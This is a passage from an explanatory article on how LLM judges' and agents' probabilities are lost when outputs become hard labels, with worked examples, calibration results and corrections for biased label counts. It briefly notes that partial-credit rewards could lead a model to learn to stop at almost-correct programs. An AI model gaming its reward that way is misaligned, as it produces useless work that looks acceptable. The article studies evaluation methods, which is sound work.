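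All of the gain came from puzzles that the AI had solved. The students had rejected about 24% of its correct answers, while the rule rejected only 5%. On the puzzles that the AI got wrong, the rule did slightly worse than the students, and recovery fell from 37.5% to 31.2%. The students had seen the same probabilities but lacked a good way to decide when to accept the AI's answer. The rule provided one by applying a cut-off to the gap between the two highest probabilities. It still needs a test with new participants, because the researchers applied it to answers they had already collected.

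## What an LLM judge's verdict leaves out

The students who solved puzzles with an AI's help could at least see its probabilities, but when one language model grades another's output, the software usually discards the probabilities and keeps a single grade. Developers use these LLM judges to moderate content, score benchmarks and test whether a model produces harmful text, because there are too many outputs for people to read.

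### How a judge produces a grade

An LLM judge is often an ordinary language model prompted to grade answers. Wang and colleagues told theirs to act as an impartial judge, to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and to rate the response with a whole number from 1 to 9. The user's question and the answer to be graded come after these instructions. Many prompts also contain a rubric that describes what each grade requires.

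A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. When the model is about to write the grade, most of the probability should be on the allowed numbers. Software with access to the probabilities of those numbers can rescale them to add up to 1, which gives the judgment distribution.

Here are the distributions for two invented answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

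| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely grade | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 4 | 4.1 |
| Answer B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 | 4 | 3.3 |

The mean weights each grade by its probability, so for A it is 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.40 + 5 × 0.35 = 4.1. A system that reports the most likely grade gives both answers a 4, although the judge gave A a 35% chance of a 5 and B no chance. If the system instead draws each grade at random, A scores higher 60% of the time, the two tie 27.5% of the time, and B scores higher 12.5% of the time.

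Rounding each mean to the nearest whole number would give A a 4 and B a 3. So a different way of choosing the single grade can sometimes separate the two answers.

### The mean against the most likely grade

Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on pairs of answers to the same question, one of which people had preferred. A judge earned a point for giving the preferred answer the higher grade and half a point for a tie. The mean did better in 92 of 120 comparisons across four judges, two collections of pairs and several kinds of prompt.

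The table shows the results for RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs, when the judges graded each answer separately. In the "reasoning first" columns, the judges wrote a short explanation before each grade.

| Judge | Reasoning first, most likely grade | Reasoning first, mean | Grade only, most likely grade | Grade only, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
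| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

Ties explain almost all of the difference. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's most likely grades were equal for 17% of the pairs, and on those pairs the mean was higher for the right answer 72% of the time. Since a tie earns half a point, breaking ties this well adds about 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points, close to the full gain of 4.0. Where the most likely grades differed, the two methods were about equally accurate. The mean helped much less when GPT-4o scored both answers in one prompt (87.6%, against 87.4% for the most likely grade).

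A finer scale didn't reduce ties when the most likely grade was used as the verdict. When Wang and colleagues let GPT-4o grade from 1 to 99, the share of ties under this method rose from 17% to 20% and accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. Language models tend to give round numbers. In one of the tests with this scale, GPT-4o gave an average probability of 0.036 to each multiple of 5 and only 0.002 to each of the numbers next to them. With the rounded mean, the finer scale cut ties from 16% to 3%.

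The mean treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which whoever wrote the rubric may not have intended. It also doesn't show how spread out the possible grades are. An answer with a 50% chance of a 1 and a 50% chance of a 5 has a mean of 3, the same as an answer certain to get a 3. Someone choosing a reply to send to a customer might well prefer the second answer. Wang and colleagues tried subtracting a measure of how far the grade might fall below the mean, which would lower the first answer to about 1.6 and leave the second at 3. This raised accuracy slightly, from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o.

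Probabilities also help when a judge has to say which of two answers is better. Judges often favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so developers commonly ask twice, with the order reversed the second time. Suppose the judge gives A a 90% chance of being better in one order and a 40% chance in the other. The verdicts are "A" and "B", which cancel out, but the average probability is 65% for A because the first preference was much stronger. With Llama-3.1-8B, combining the probabilities before choosing a verdict raised accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%.

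### Reasoning before grading

In Wang and colleagues' tests, when LLM judges scored answers and the researchers took the mean, the judges were more accurate without first explaining their reasons in 30 of 40 cases.

Judges' grade distributions were narrower when they explained their reasoning before grading. On RewardBench, with grades rescaled from 0 to 1, reasoning first reduced the average standard deviation from 0.103 to 0.039 for GPT-4o and from 0.101 to 0.060 for Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the model committing to one line of reasoning and losing its initial uncertainty.

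A narrow distribution may therefore make the grade look more certain than it is. Suppose an answer contains a subtle factual error, and the judge's explanation mentions it half the time. When it does, the judge puts 95% probability on a grade of 2, and otherwise on a grade of 5. Either way, a single run shows a confident grade. Running the judge many times and averaging would reveal the disagreement, but Wang and colleagues didn't test that.

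The experiments also used only one reasoning prompt for each setting, on models from 2024 or earlier, so newer models that reason at length could behave differently. Reasoning did help smaller models that had to name the better of two answers. Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy on the other collection, MT-Bench, was 75.4% with an explanation and 33.4% without one, even with the mean, because a distribution is useful only if the judge can do the task.

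### Other ways to get a finer rating

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 LLM judges grade answers to 5,000 questions, sampling ten grades per answer from each judge. The most consistent judges gave an answer their most common grade for it 70% to 80% of the time, and some did so only 40% to 50% of the time. The grades also bunched near the top of the scale, with some judges giving an average of 7 to 8 out of 10 to answers that had lost a comparison.

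When a Llama model with 70 billion parameters graded answers from 1 to 5, it gave the preferred answer a higher grade in 50.1% of pairs and tied the two answers in 42.5%. On a scale from 1 to 10, ties fell to 27.1%.

Girrbach and colleagues then compared the written grade with three ratings that use more of what the model computes. The first was the mean of the distribution. The second was the probability of "yes" when the model was asked whether the answer was good. The third came from a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity just before it writes the grade. The table shows how often each method rated the preferred answer higher, averaged over ten collections of pairs. When written grades tied, the researchers picked a winner at random.

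| Judge | Written grade, 1 to 10 | Mean | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus-v2 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

The mean was the best simple method for three of the judges but clearly the wrong one for the other two. Prometheus, which its developers had trained specially to grade answers, didn't follow the new prompts. Qwen3 followed them, but its mean grades had a slight negative correlation with the reference rankings from GPT-5-mini. The probe still worked for both judges, which suggests that they contained useful information about quality that their output probabilities didn't reflect. A developer can't assume that the mean will help a new judge without testing it.

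Asking a judge to compare two answers directly can also recover information that a grade leaves out. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 to score answers from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different scores and tied 67% of the pairs of answers to the same question. Landesberg then asked GPT-5 which answer was better in each of 7,000 pairs. On those pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. Picking the better answer by direct comparison captured 61.2% of the possible improvement over a random choice, compared with 21.1% when picking by score. The sample included 500 deliberately easy pairs, which inflate these figures.

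In 3,662 of the pairs, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score although the reference ratings favoured one. When it compared the two answers directly, it nearly always chose one, and 78.5% of those choices were correct. But comparing every pair takes much more work as the number of answers grows, since 22 answers make 231 pairs. Landesberg also found that the benefit of direct comparison was less consistent when the judge had to choose among four answers with a limited number of comparisons.

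### Answers with more than one defensible grade

Developers usually check a judge by comparing its grades with people's. Several people rate each answer, and the developer merges their ratings into one "correct" label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that this method can lead developers to choose the wrong judge, because some answers have more than one reasonable rating. A sarcastic reply might be toxic between strangers and harmless between friends, and the instructions may not say which to assume.

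Suppose 100 people rate such a reply. Thirty think it is toxic, 40 think it isn't, and 30 think either answer is reasonable. If everyone has to choose one answer, between 30 and 60 people will say "toxic", depending on how the last group chooses. The same opinions could therefore produce either label by majority vote. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the original opinions can't be recovered from the forced choices unless the instructions tell raters what to do in unclear cases.

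To see how this affects the choice of a judge, suppose there are 100 comments to label "toxic" or "not toxic". Only one label is reasonable for 60 of them. Both are reasonable for the other 40, but people choose "not toxic" when forced to pick one. Judge X agrees with people about which labels are reasonable for all 100 comments, but chooses "toxic" for the 40 unclear ones when forced to pick. Judge Y gets 50 of the 60 clear comments right and considers only "not toxic" reasonable for the 40 unclear ones. On forced choices, X agrees with people 60% of the time and Y 90%. But a moderator who wants to remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic, and who sees all the labels each judge considers reasonable, would make the right decision on all 100 comments with X and on only 50 with Y.

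The remedy is to let people and judges select every answer they consider reasonable. The developer then compares how often people selected each answer with how often the judge did across its runs. Whoever uses the judge can decide how to treat the unclear cases. To reduce the rating work, the developer can collect both forced-choice and select-all ratings for just 100 items, then use them to estimate what people meant by their forced choices on the rest. This worked almost as well in the experiments. Another remedy is to add a "maybe" answer and instruct raters to choose it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

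Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the usual method selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected by the new method. In an earlier version of the paper, with eight models, Mistral Small's decisions about toxic comments were the most consistent with people's, but it ranked second to last when the researchers used forced choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on forced choices, although its decisions were 30% less consistent than Mistral Small's.

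The researchers had only people's forced choices, so these rankings depend on assumptions about which other answers people would have accepted. They tried a range of values based on how the judges behaved. If people rarely consider a second answer reasonable, some measures that use the whole spread of forced choices do nearly as well as the new method. The evidence that a forced choice can mislead is therefore stronger than the evidence about how often it does.

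A judgment distribution doesn't solve this problem by itself. A judge that puts 50% on "toxic" might lack the information to decide, or both answers might be reasonable. The spread of the distribution isn't a good guide to whether people disagree, either. For answers that several people had compared, Wang and colleagues found that the spread of the judge's distribution usually correlated with the spread of people's judgments at between 0.14 and 0.27.

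### The case for pass or fail

In *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025), the machine learning engineer Hamel Husain recommends grading outputs as pass or fail rather than on a scale from 1 to 5. The difference between a 3 and a 4 is subjective, and two people may draw it in different places. People also retreat to the middle of the scale to avoid a hard decision. With pass or fail, they have to decide what counts as a failure, which makes the criteria clearer and the labels more consistent. It is also quicker, because nobody debates whether an answer deserves a 3 or a 4. Husain acknowledges that engineers like the 1 to 5 scale because it seems to carry more information and to show gradual improvement.

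To avoid losing detail, Husain suggests splitting a vague quality into several checks. A developer can list five facts that the answer should include and check each one, instead of rating factual accuracy from 1 to 5. A result of "4 out of 5" still shows progress and has a clear meaning. Husain advises starting with pass/fail labels to learn what bad outputs look like, and considers numerical ratings an advanced tool that most teams don't need.

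This is practical advice, given without measurements. It claims that a scale needs larger samples than a two-category label to detect a difference, which conflicts with the usual statistical result that reducing a measurement to two categories wastes data. The claim could still be right if people use the scale so inconsistently that most of the extra detail is noise. That is plausible when they rate "helpfulness" without a rubric, but less so when every grade has a precise description.

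Husain's argument is about which question to ask, so a developer can accept it and still keep the judge's probabilities. A judge that has to answer "pass" or "fail" still computes a probability for each. Suppose it checks an answer for five facts, and the calibrated probabilities that they are present are 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.55. If the software keeps only the likelier verdict each time, it reports "5 out of 5". But the expected number of facts present is 3.9, and if the checks are independent, the chance that all five are present is only about 25%. The score is misleading, even though the questions are clear, because the software rounded each probability up to a "pass".

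The probability of a pass doesn't measure quality. An answer that barely meets the standard and an excellent one can both have a 99% chance of passing. Girrbach and colleagues found that the probabilities of "yes" were mostly close to 0 or 1. For the four judges that could follow the prompt, these probabilities had an average correlation of between 0.46 and 0.53 with reference ratings from 1 to 5. The mean grade had a correlation of about 0.6 for three of those judges. A developer who wants to know how good an answer is, not just whether it is good enough, needs a scale or more checks.

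Guerdan and colleagues' "maybe" differs from the middle grades Husain dislikes because it has one defined meaning, whereas a 3 out of 5 can mean average quality, doubt or a wish to move on. Guerdan and colleagues would also accept a yes-or-no question if the instructions settled the unclear cases, for instance by telling raters to fail any answer that could reasonably count as toxic. Husain's clear criteria would have much the same effect.

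### Whether to trust a judge's probabilities

A judge can rank answers correctly and still be badly overconfident. We can simulate overconfidence by squaring the judge's probabilities for each score, then rescaling them to add up to 1 for each answer. This raises the mean score from 4.1 to 4.17 for answer A and from 3.3 to 3.55 for answer B. A still ranks above B, but B now passes if the pass mark is 3.5.

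Checking calibration requires an outcome to compare with the probabilities, such as whether a solution to a maths problem is right. No such outcome can settle whether a reply deserved a 4 for helpfulness. The best available standard is people's ratings, which are hard to merge. On MT-Bench, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's preferences with the average of people's preferences. Using GPT-4o's mean grade instead of its most likely grade reduced the squared error from 0.145 to 0.097. This substantial improvement partly reflects better choices between answers and doesn't prove that the probabilities were calibrated.

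The reliability of the probability also depends on how it is obtained. Landesberg compared the probabilities of the judge's output tokens with the probabilities the judge stated when asked how likely one answer was to be better. The average gap between the probability and the actual success rate was 0.27 for the token probabilities and 0.12 for the stated ones. The judgment distribution consists of token probabilities, so it may be useful for ranking answers but unreliable for estimating the chance of an error.

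Stated probabilities can be much worse than that. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, asked 13 judges for the probability that an answer was correct, in eight kinds of task that included maths, summaries and computer code. The eight small judges, with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, had an average Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.414 before any correction. That is worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by answering "50%" every time.

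Some judges need only a small correction. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a model that checks answers against a reference answer. The model's probabilities were already reasonably calibrated, and dividing their log-odds by 1.75 made the calibration almost perfect. This correction, called temperature scaling, turns a stated 95% into 84%. It resembles the correction for the ovarian tumour model, with *a* set to 0 and *b* set to 1/1.75.

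But a correction that works for one task may fail for another. Afrin and Shihab fitted corrections on one kind of task and applied them to the others, for 1,176 transfers in all. The difference between the two tasks in the share of correct answers was a weak predictor of failure. Its correlation with failure was 0.25 for answers from one model, which was compatible with no relationship, and 0.09 for answers from another.

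Labelling a few answers from the new task worked better. Corrections fitted to the old task with a and b both free did harm in 34% of transfers, compared with 9% for temperature scaling fitted to 16 labelled answers from the new task. Each test had only 24 answers, so individual results are noisy. Afrin and Shihab also prove that unlabelled answers from a new task cannot guarantee calibration there without further assumptions, because two tasks can look identical until someone checks which answers are correct.

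## Labels passed between programs and counted as facts

An LLM judge's verdict often goes to another program, which may combine it with other verdicts, count it or use it to train a model. Suppose a fact-checking system splits an answer into claims, and a judge compares each claim with a source. Two of the claims each have a 60% chance of being supported, so the judge labels both "supported". A later program's conclusion depends on both claims. The program receives two "supported" labels and reports that the conclusion is supported too. If the claims are independent, the chance that both are supported is 0.60 × 0.60, or 36%.

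Each label was the better guess and the later program's logic was sound, but the conclusion is probably wrong. The later program could not correct for this because it receives the same label for a claim with 60% confidence as for one with 99%.

### How doubt adds up along a chain

The figure of 36% assumes independence. If both claims have probability p and the correlation between them is r, the chance that both are supported is

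p² + r × p × (1 − p)

which is 0.36 + 0.24r here. Two claims that rest on the same sentence in the source may stand or fall together, in which case r is 1 and the chance is 60%. At a correlation of 0.5 it is 48%, and if the claims tend to exclude each other it can be as low as 20%. So even a program that received both probabilities would need to know how the claims are related.

AI agents, language models that plan and use tools over many steps, produce longer chains. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct is 60% if the steps are independent, but can be anywhere from 50% to 95% if they aren't. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) also gives a counterexample showing that calibrated steps don't guarantee a calibrated chain. In the paper's experiments, with four models and up to 50 steps, errors at different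 steps were correlated because each step builds on the agent's earlier output. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

### Keeping several candidates

Language software had this problem long before chatbots. Suppose one program works out which "Dr Lee" a document mentions, and a second looks up where that person works. The first program gives Anna Lee a 40% chance, Brian Lee 35% and Carol Lee 25%. Anna works in Canada and the other two in Britain. If the first program passes on only its best guess, the second answers "Canada", even though there is a 60% chance that Dr Lee works in Britain.

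The classic remedy is to pass on several candidate labels with their probabilities. Running every later step on every candidate soon takes a lot of computation, since five candidates at each of four steps make 625 combinations. Finkel, Manning and Ng (2006) used sampling instead in *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors*. Their method draws one candidate at each step according to its probability, runs the pipeline to the end, repeats this many times and takes the most common final answer. It improved results on two language tasks, including deciding whether one text implies another.

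### Confidence passed between agents

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, describe the same loss in chains of language-model agents. An agent that gives its chosen search query a 95% probability can send the search engine the same text as an agent that is split 36%, 34% and 30% between three queries. They call it "confidence laundering" when later agents trust such an output more than they should. A later agent can reassess the output, but that doesn't recover the alternatives the first agent considered.

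*Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) most directly measures how useful a passed probability is. The researchers trained pairs of agents, built on the small model Qwen3-8B, to answer questions that require facts from several documents. The first agent answers part of the question and reports the probability that its answer is correct. The second agent uses that answer to complete the rest, and can search again if the probability is low. In other tasks, the second agent reviews the first one's solution to a logic or maths problem.

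The table shows the percentage of correct final answers. In the last two columns, the researchers hid the confidence number from the agents trained to use it or replaced it with a random one.

| Task | Trained without confidence | Confidence passed | Confidence hidden | Random number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, one earlier report | 47.5 | 59.0 | 50.0 | 49.3 |
| Search, two earlier reports | 54.8 | 61.5 | 55.0 | 54.8 |
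| Logic review | 73.9 | 76.6 | 76.3 | 73.9 |
| Maths review | 72.9 | 78.7 | 77.4 | 73.1 |

The number mattered a lot in the search tasks, although hiding it from agents that had learned to expect it probably exaggerates its value. It mattered little in the review tasks. Hiding it lowered the maths score by only 1.3 points, so most of the 5.8-point gain there must have come from the training. A reviewer with the full solution can check the steps, whereas an agent that receives a fact from a search has less information for judging whether it is right.

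The probability also has to be well calibrated. When Fan and colleagues removed the part of the training that directly calibrated the probabilities, accuracy with two reports fell to 51.8%, below the 54.8% accuracy of agents that passed no confidence. With one report, though, agents that passed the poorly calibrated probability were still more accurate than those that passed no confidence (52.4% against 47.5%).

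Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, tested a method that needs no training. They asked an agent to write down its confidence and its reasons for doubt at every step, and kept these notes in its memory. On simulated household tasks, the notes alone raised the success rate only from 63.6% to 65.7%. It reached 74.3% when low confidence also triggered a second look, in which the agent generated three alternative actions and chose among them. The second look adds delay and model calls, and it sometimes made the agent more confident in a plan that later failed.

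Other methods need repeated runs, token probabilities or a collection of labelled runs. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that developers who use a model through a company's interface typically have none of these.

Early doubts may also be irrelevant to the outcome. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five models on long research tasks. When they compared a random successful run with a random failed one, the agent's stated confidence at the end was higher for the successful run 85% of the time. Halfway through, no measure of uncertainty could tell the two apart more than 60% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. Agents often abandon one line of search and start another, so doubt about the abandoned one is a poor guide to the final answer. Letting the agent finish and restarting if its final confidence was low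 worked better than intervening midway.

### When a probability isn't enough

Sometimes the next program needs the evidence itself. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which one the warehouse delivered. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance that the delivery matches the order, whichever type it has seen. Combining the two reports still gives 50%, but if the agents exchange the connector types, they can tell whether the delivery matches.

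In their test of 60 such orders, which also involved capacity and temperature limits, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer 44 times, while passing on the specifications gave it all 60 times. Probabilities were enough in another task, where three sensors took separate readings of one machine with unrelated errors. Even then, the program that combines them has to count shared evidence only once. If two agents have read the same inspection report and each puts the chance of a fault at 80%, treating their estimates as independent would raise the figure to 94% without any new evidence.

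Passing on everything can require the receiving model to do more reasoning. When Chu and Shen sent a model a complete table of 1,024 entries in compressed form, it looked up the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases. It got all 25 right with a larger allowance for reasoning.

### Why a count of labels is biased

Many users of LLM judges care less about any one answer than about an overall figure, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are harmful. Mistakes in the individual labels usually don't cancel out in that figure.

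In an earlier example, a program with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity labelled 180 of 1,000 patients positive, although only 100 had the disease. A judge with the same error rates flags 180 of 1,000 answers as harmful when only 100 are, so the developer sees a rate of 18% when the true rate is 10%. Judging a million answers would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 18%.

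*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the standard correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. The observed rate is made up of true and false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

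For the chatbot, the corrected rate is (0.18 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.08/0.80, or 10%. The correction fixes the total but can't identify which 90 of the 180 flags are false.

The bias also distorts comparisons. If a new version of the chatbot halves the true rate to 5%, the judge flags 14% of its answers, so a 50% reduction looks like a 22% reduction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. For this judge, the dividing line is a true rate of 50%.

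If the judge's probabilities are calibrated, adding them up instead of counting labels avoids the problem, as it did for the answer checked for five facts. But Afrin and Shihab found that calibration may not carry over to a new task, so someone still has to check some answers by hand.

### Correcting the count with human labels

Developers can only estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, using answers that people have also labelled, and the correction can magnify any error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. An error of 2 percentage points in the observed rate becomes 2.5 points after correction if sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, and 10 points if both are 60%.

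Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs, and the researchers used a random tenth of the human votes to estimate the model's error rates. The correction removed nearly all the bias in the win rates of six chatbots. But the 95% confidence intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to distinguish between chatbots of similar quality.

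A developer who has human labels could also ignore the judge and estimate the rate from those labels alone. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to improve on this, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity helps only if both are at least about 85%, even with unlimited answers to judge. At 90%, it helps only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. For the chatbot with 10% harmful answers, the developer would therefore get a more precise estimate from the human labels alone.

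Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates a rate from many model labels and a few human ones. It takes the model judge's rate on all the answers and adds the average difference, human minus judge, on a sample that people have also labelled. Suppose the judge flags 18% of 10,000 answers as harmful. If it flags 90 answers in a random sample of 500 and people find 50 harmful in the same sample, the difference is −8 percentage points and the estimate is 10%.

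The sample has to resemble the rest of the answers. Suppose the developer uses an old labelled set in which half the answers are harmful. The same judge flags 50% of that set, which equals the true share, so the estimate stays at 18%. The Rogan-Gladen correction still gives 10%, because it requires only that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. That assumption can also fail, for example if a new chatbot's harmful answers are subtler and the judge misses more of them.

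A judge's reported confidence can also help determine which answers people should check. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that sends an answer to a person when the AI's report leaves enough doubt to justify the cost of a human check. In numerical experiments, the procedure cost up to 39% less than using only people or only AI, whichever was cheaper.

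### When the labels decide a study's conclusion

Social scientists increasingly use language models to label texts, then test whether the labels differ between groups. If the model's error rates are the same in both groups, a real difference looks smaller and may go unnoticed. If the error rates differ, the labels can show a difference that doesn't exist.

For example, suppose 10% of the texts from each of two parties mention immigration, and the model finds 90% of them. It also wrongly labels 10% of the first party's other texts and 15% of the second's as mentioning immigration, perhaps because of the second party's vocabulary. In total, it labels 18% of the first party's texts and 22.5% of the second's as mentioning immigration. With 1,000 texts from each party, this false difference would be statistically significant in a standard test (p = 0.01), and labelling more texts would only make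 it look more certain.

In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how often labelling errors change a study's conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models, collected 13 million labels and used them to test 2,361 hypotheses. The conclusion was wrong for about 31% of hypotheses with the best models and about half with the smallest. Most of the wrong conclusions were failures to detect a real effect. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some tests of political ideology. It approached 70% for results close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

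By choosing among the models and a few wordings of the prompt, a dishonest researcher could find a "significant" effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses where there was no real effect, and reverse the direction of 68.3% of the real effects.

More capable models made fewer errors, so the newest ones should do better than those in the study. But the nature of the task explained 21% of the variation in risk, while the model's accuracy explained only 8%. Human labels protected better against false discoveries. With only 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction. Statistical corrections reduced false positives to the intended level but increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

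### Labels as filters and rewards

Developers also use verdicts to choose training data. If a developer deletes every answer that the chatbot's judge flags, 820 of the 1,000 remain and only 10 of those are harmful. This lowers the harmful share from 10% to 1.2% but also removes 90 good answers. That loss may be acceptable if good answers are plentiful. It matters more if the 90 have something in common, such as discussing medicine frankly, because the new model will then be trained on few examples of it.

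With a score, the developer could choose how strict to be. Fan and colleagues ranked their system's answers by its final confidence. The most confident fifth were 86% to 97% correct, depending on the task, compared with 59% to 79% for all answers. A filter that received only "pass" could not have picked out that fifth. These were finished answers, not training data, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain from training on them.

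When a verdict serves as a reward, a near miss and a clear failure usually get the same value. In Fan and colleagues' training method, a model writes eight answers to a question. Each earns 1 if it is correct and properly formatted, and 0 otherwise. The method then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight earn a 1, each of those gets +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. An attempt in which the model found the right documents but misread a date gets the same −0.58 as one in which it never searched. If all eight are wrong, they all get zero, and the model learns nothing from the better attempts.

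The same system had a graded reward for confidence, equal to 1 minus the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. A wrong answer earns 0.99 at 10% confidence and 0.19 at 90%. Removing this reward lowered accuracy by 1.5 points in the search task with one report, 7.0 with two reports, 2.6 in logic and 0.6 in maths. This is evidence for grading confidence, but it doesn't measure what a model loses when near misses earn nothing. Partial credit can also backfire, because a model could learn to stop at almost correct programs, which may be useless.

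### When a hard label is good enough

Hard labels have advantages. Shi and colleagues, who want agents to pass on their uncertainty, accept that discrete outputs are useful because other software can execute them. A search engine, for example, takes a single query rather than a distribution over queries. A label also takes up almost no storage or bandwidth. An auditor can take 200 claims marked "supported", read the sources and count the mistakes, and a developer can write a test that fails whenever a known falsehood gets that label.

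Hard labels can even teach a model to give graded probabilities. Fan and colleagues calibrated their agents using only right-or-wrong outcomes, but these labels recorded what was actually correct rather than another model's rounded guesses.

These advantages outweigh the loss when the next program can check the work, as in the maths reviews, or when the only alternative is a badly calibrated number. They may also outweigh it when a developer needs only a total and has measured the judge's error rates. The case is weaker when an action is hard to undo or when many uncertain labels feed into one conclusion. If each label has a 99% chance of being correct and the errors are independent, a conclusion that needs two correct labels has about a 98% chance of being right, but one that needs fifty has about a 61% chance.

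## How an AI system should name its own outputs

The supplier of a chest program can choose the program's wording once and test it on readers. A chatbot writes a new sentence for every answer, so its developer can influence the wording only through training and instructions.

### Choosing the words for a fixed output

The first choice in naming an output is the verb. "Nodule detected" implies that there is a nodule, because nobody can detect something that isn't there. At the error rates in the first table, the phrase would be false for 16% of the patients it described. People can easily read "no nodule detected" as "no nodule", as they can with "negative". "Suspected nodule" expresses doubt but not how much. Radiologists also use "suspected" for their own judgements, so a reader may assume that a person has looked at the image.

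"Estimated chance of a nodule: 30%" is clearer, provided someone has calibrated the program. If nobody has, the supplier should write something like "nodule score: 30 out of 100 (not a percentage chance)".

One objection to giving a probability is that it looks more exact than it is. Suppose a hospital checks the program on 100 patients who scored about 0.30, and 30 of them have a nodule. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 21% to 39%. With 1,000 patients, it would run from 27% to 33%. The hospital would need more than 3 million patients to justify a decimal place, as in "29.7%".

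When an estimate is uncertain, the system should write "about 30%" rather than "negative", because the label depends on the same uncertain estimate and hides it. Rounding should be finer near the reader's own cut-off. For example, a doctor who orders scans above 10% needs to tell 8% from 12%.

Two calibrated programs can also give the same patient different estimates. If smoking doubles the odds of a nodule, a program whose input includes the fact that the woman with the cough smokes would estimate 46% instead of 30%. Both figures can be right on average for the patients who receive them, so the output should list the information used to make the estimate.

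An AI system should state the cut-off for each label and who set it. For example, "Negative (below the supplier's cut-off of 50%)" shows a doctor that the supplier, not the hospital, decided how to weigh a missed nodule against an unnecessary scan.

Which error rate a system should report depends on what the reader sees and how they use it. A doctor who sees only "negative" needs the false omission rate, which was 4% in the first table, and a description of the patients it came from. If the doctor also sees the estimate "30%", the system should omit the 4%, because the estimate is specific to this patient. Someone counting labels needs sensitivity and specificity to correct the total. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a statement from five radiology societies, says users should also know a system's purpose, its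 expected accuracy and the conditions in which it works as intended.

The label "undetermined" is more useful when the program has no valid estimate than when the probability is in the middle of the scale, because a 50% chance of a nodule is a clear reason to order a scan. The program may have no valid estimate if, for example, the image is blurred or the patient is a child and the supplier tested the program only on adults. The output should give the reason, since a blurred image calls for another X-ray and an untested age group calls for a radiologist. Some middle probabilities do justify waiting. In the earlier example with a repeat X-ray, waiting was best between about 3% and 29%. A label for that range should name the action, "repeat in six weeks", rather than imply that the program failed.

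The output should state what the program did not examine, limited to things a reader would expect it to have checked. A program that looks for eight findings should write "none of the eight findings scored above the cut-off", with the eight listed, instead of "no findings". The FDA's guidance also recommends that decision-support software report missing, corrupted or unexpected input data. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two of the agency's staff (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), advises putting the information most relevant to the decision first and making further detail available, to avoid overloading the reader.

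### One estimate for three recipients

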